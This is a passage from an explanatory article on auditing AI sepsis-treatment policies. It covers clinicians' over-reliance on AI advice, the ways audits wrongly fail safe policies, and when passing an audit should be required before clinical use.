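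At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 8 of them, along with 287 safe ones. Doctors might also be less alert in practice than in the study, where a third of the advice was unsafe and nobody was under time pressure. The unsafe doses in the study were extreme, which made them much more obvious errors than a 15% cut in vasopressor as lactate rises.

Trust can make plausible errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Telling clinicians that a policy has passed a safety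 audit could have the same effect as those ten correct suggestions.

Sivaraman and colleagues then tested how doctors use imperfect advice in complex cases. They gave each of 228 US critical-care physicians up to six written sepsis cases and showed the system's advice in all but one. Each physician saw the advice in one of three formats. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The table compares how often physicians chose an optimal treatment with how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

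| Advice shown | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format gave results significantly different from those of unaided physicians, but physicians did significantly better when shown a single recommendation than when shown options to avoid. With a single recommendation, they often improved on poor advice by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as the next vasopressor level. Yet they chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

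The same system can therefore lead to better or worse decisions depending on how the screen presents its advice, and no audit of the policy alone would detect this difference. The experiment also relies on expert opinion to define the optimal choices, so it doesn't show which format would save more patients.

A hospital can look for misuse by recording each recommendation and the dose the doctor gave, then having experts judge a sample of the recommendations without knowing what happened. If doctors override good and poor advice equally often, their review isn't protecting patients. Before the policy is deployed, the auditor can run a simulation with the doctors who will use it. Some of the advice should contain the subtle errors that the audit looked for. In half the cases, doctors should write down their own plan before seeing the advice, so the auditor can check whether this helps them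 notice the errors.

### When a sound policy fails

A policy that treats patients well can also fail an audit. The altered patient may be impossible, such as one whose MAP is lower than their diastolic pressure. The expected response may also be out of date. For example, a policy that holds the dose steady in a 75-year-old with a MAP of 62 fails a test based on the 2021 sepsis guideline.

Safe policies may often fail an audit even when its tests are fairly good. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate policies are unsafe, and an audit fails 80% of the unsafe policies and 20% of the safe ones. It fails 16 unsafe policies and 16 safe ones, so half the policies that fail are safe.

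A false failure can do more harm than delaying a policy, because developers may try to fix a fault that isn't there. If they penalise the policy for holding the dose steady in the 75-year-old, it will learn to give older patients more vasopressor. Lower blood pressure targets may suit this age group better, so the change could make a good policy harmful.

The auditor should rebuild each failed case with consistent values and ask clinicians who haven't seen the policy's dose whether the expectation applies to that patient. To limit the risk of explaining away every unwelcome result, the auditor should decide before the audit which reasons can cancel a failure, and review an equal number of passes in the same way. If simulated patients with impossible values account for a third of the failures, they may account for many of the passes too.

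### Whether passing is necessary for safe use

Ren and Liao describe their audit as a necessary safety screen. On this view, a policy that fails is unfit for use. The argument has four premises:

1. A safe policy responds to a worsening patient as good medicine requires.
2. The auditor's expectation correctly states what good medicine requires.
3. The altered patient is someone the policy could meet in use.
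4. Only a wrong response produces a failing score.

If all four are true, only unsafe policies fail, but if any of them is false, a safe policy can fail too.

MedDT's lactate result falls short on the last three premises. The evidence for expecting a rise in treatment is weak, some of the altered patients were probably impossible, and the score combined two drugs. The result is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that MedDT is unsafe.

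The blood-pressure result on MIMIC-IV is stronger, because few doctors would defend giving less vasopressor at a low mean arterial pressure when heart rate and lactate are worse too. The altered patients had flaws, such as unchanged systolic pressures, but both scenarios had the same flaws, so they are less likely to explain the difference.

Festor and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. Nobody knows the correct doses in sepsis, and a learned policy is meant to improve on current care, so some of its best recommendations may look wrong to doctors. An audit that enforced current opinion would reject those along with the dangerous ones. This objection applies mainly to expectations about the size of a dose. A better policy might well use half as much vasopressor as doctors do, but it is hard to see how cutting the drug as MAP falls from 65 to 50 could help a patient on full treatment.

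The first premise also depends on how the hospital uses the policy. If a reliable rule blocks every vasopressor reduction while MAP is below 65, the combined system may be safe even though the policy alone fails. A failure at a lactate of 12 matters little if the hospital uses the policy only in patients with a lactate below 4.

A policy therefore has to pass an audit only when the expected response is well established, the simulated patient could exist, the score measures the right thing and the test matches the intended use. A hospital can still set a stricter rule as a precaution, since it doesn't need proof that a policy is dangerous to keep it away from patients. While no trial has shown that the policy helps patients, waiting for an explanation of a failed test does little harm. MedDT's blood-pressure result is enough to justify waiting, but its lactate result is a reason to correct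 the test and repeat it.
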